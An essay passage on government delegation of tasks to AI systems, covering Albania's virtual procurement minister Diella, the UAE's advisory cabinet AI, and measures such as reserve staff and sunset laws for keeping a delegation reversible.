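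Albania announced a much larger delegation on 11 September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named a virtual minister, Diella, to oversee all public procurement (IntelliNews, *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, 2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's services website. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

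According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), however, the president's decree left Diella off the list of ministers because the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A month after the announcement, Diella was still answering simple questions on the website. The government had published nothing about the system's code, training data or human supervision, and there was no evidence that Diella decided anything.

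Kayser-Bril saw a danger that people could misuse the announced power, whatever the machine's own aims. Wiener had earlier raised the same worry about a machine's owners. Officials and companies that collude over a tender risk leaving evidence, but if a program that nobody can audit picks the winner, someone can alter its code or training data to favour a company and leave no trace.

Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that nobody had been indicted and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. It added that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee procurement. An actress whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses has also sued the government.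 A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the lawsuit proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026). According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to gather papers for every bid. A second AI system, Gjoni, will work on particular procurement processes. These plans give AI single tasks and fall well short of letting a machine award contracts by itself.

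Even so, such tasks can decide who wins. If officials have time to examine only the 50 riskiest bids out of 1,000, the program that ranks the risks determines which 950 go unexamined. An error in a company's virtual file could affect every bid it makes, whereas a company that submits its own papers can correct them each time.

In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, Rama promises that the process will be "manually auditable" and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it. Losing bidders would make good auditors, since they know the business and have a strong motive to find mistakes. But Rama describes their wish to see every page as a phase the country will pass through before people accept that the right companies win. If he is right, people will check less as their trust grows, and a fault that appeared later might go unnoticed for a long time.

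In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates government announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Its announced powers are to analyse decisions as ministers consider them and to give technical advice, so formally it stays within what Lem accepted. In practice, that depends on how often ministers reject the advice, which outsiders could judge only if the cabinet published the advice alongside its decisions.

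The same announcement gave the system an advisory seat on the boards of federal bodies and state companies. This could make it harder for a cabinet to get an independent second opinion. If ministers doubt the system's forecast of electricity demand and ask the state power company for its own, the company's board may base its answer on the same system. Two human advisers can also make the same mistake, but they are less likely to have all their mistakes in common.

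### Keeping a delegation reversible

Lem's distinction would be easier to maintain if a society could always take a task back. Chile's managers could have done so at any time, because they had never stopped running their factories. Poland and the Netherlands dropped their programs after court rulings, and officials there went on handling unemployment and fraud without them.

A government can lose the ability to do without a machine even if nobody decides to give it up. Suppose 40 clerks evaluate a country's tenders when a machine takes over the work, and 20 could do it in an emergency. If a tenth of the remaining clerks leave each year and nobody replaces them, 21 are left after six years and 19 after seven. The government could still switch the machine off then, but doing so would halt public purchasing. It may not notice the change, since the machine is working and each departure saves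 a salary.

To prevent this, the government would have to keep at least 20 trained clerks and give them real tenders to evaluate, perhaps a randomly chosen 5 per cent. This costs money and gives up some of the machine's advantages on those tenders. In return, the clerks keep their skills, and the government can keep comparing their results with the machine's. It would also need records that people can read without the machine, and a contract that lets it take those records to another supplier.

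Offices that depend on each other's machines also have to practise together for working without them. Ten offices might each have a plan for a week without their program, but all ten plans might rely on the same 20 reserve staff. Only a rehearsal in which several programs stop at once would reveal the shortage.

A law could end the delegation after, say, four years unless parliament renews it. The burden of making a case would then fall on people who want to keep the machine rather than on those who want it removed. But the law works only together with the reserve staff, because without clerks to do the work, parliament would have to renew the delegation even if it wanted the machine removed.

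Ending a delegation doesn't undo what the machine has done. In Lem's medicine case, people could switch the regulator off the day they discovered the mutations, but the mutations would remain. It is therefore safer to delegate tasks whose effects people can quickly correct, such as scheduling appointments or drafting documents, than tasks that change people's bodies or who owns what.

It also matters who reviews the delegation. Albania's decree puts Rama in charge of Diella, so the person best placed to end the experiment has staked his reputation on it. A parliamentary committee would be more independent, provided it did not rely on the machine, or another copy of it, to assess how well the machine was working.
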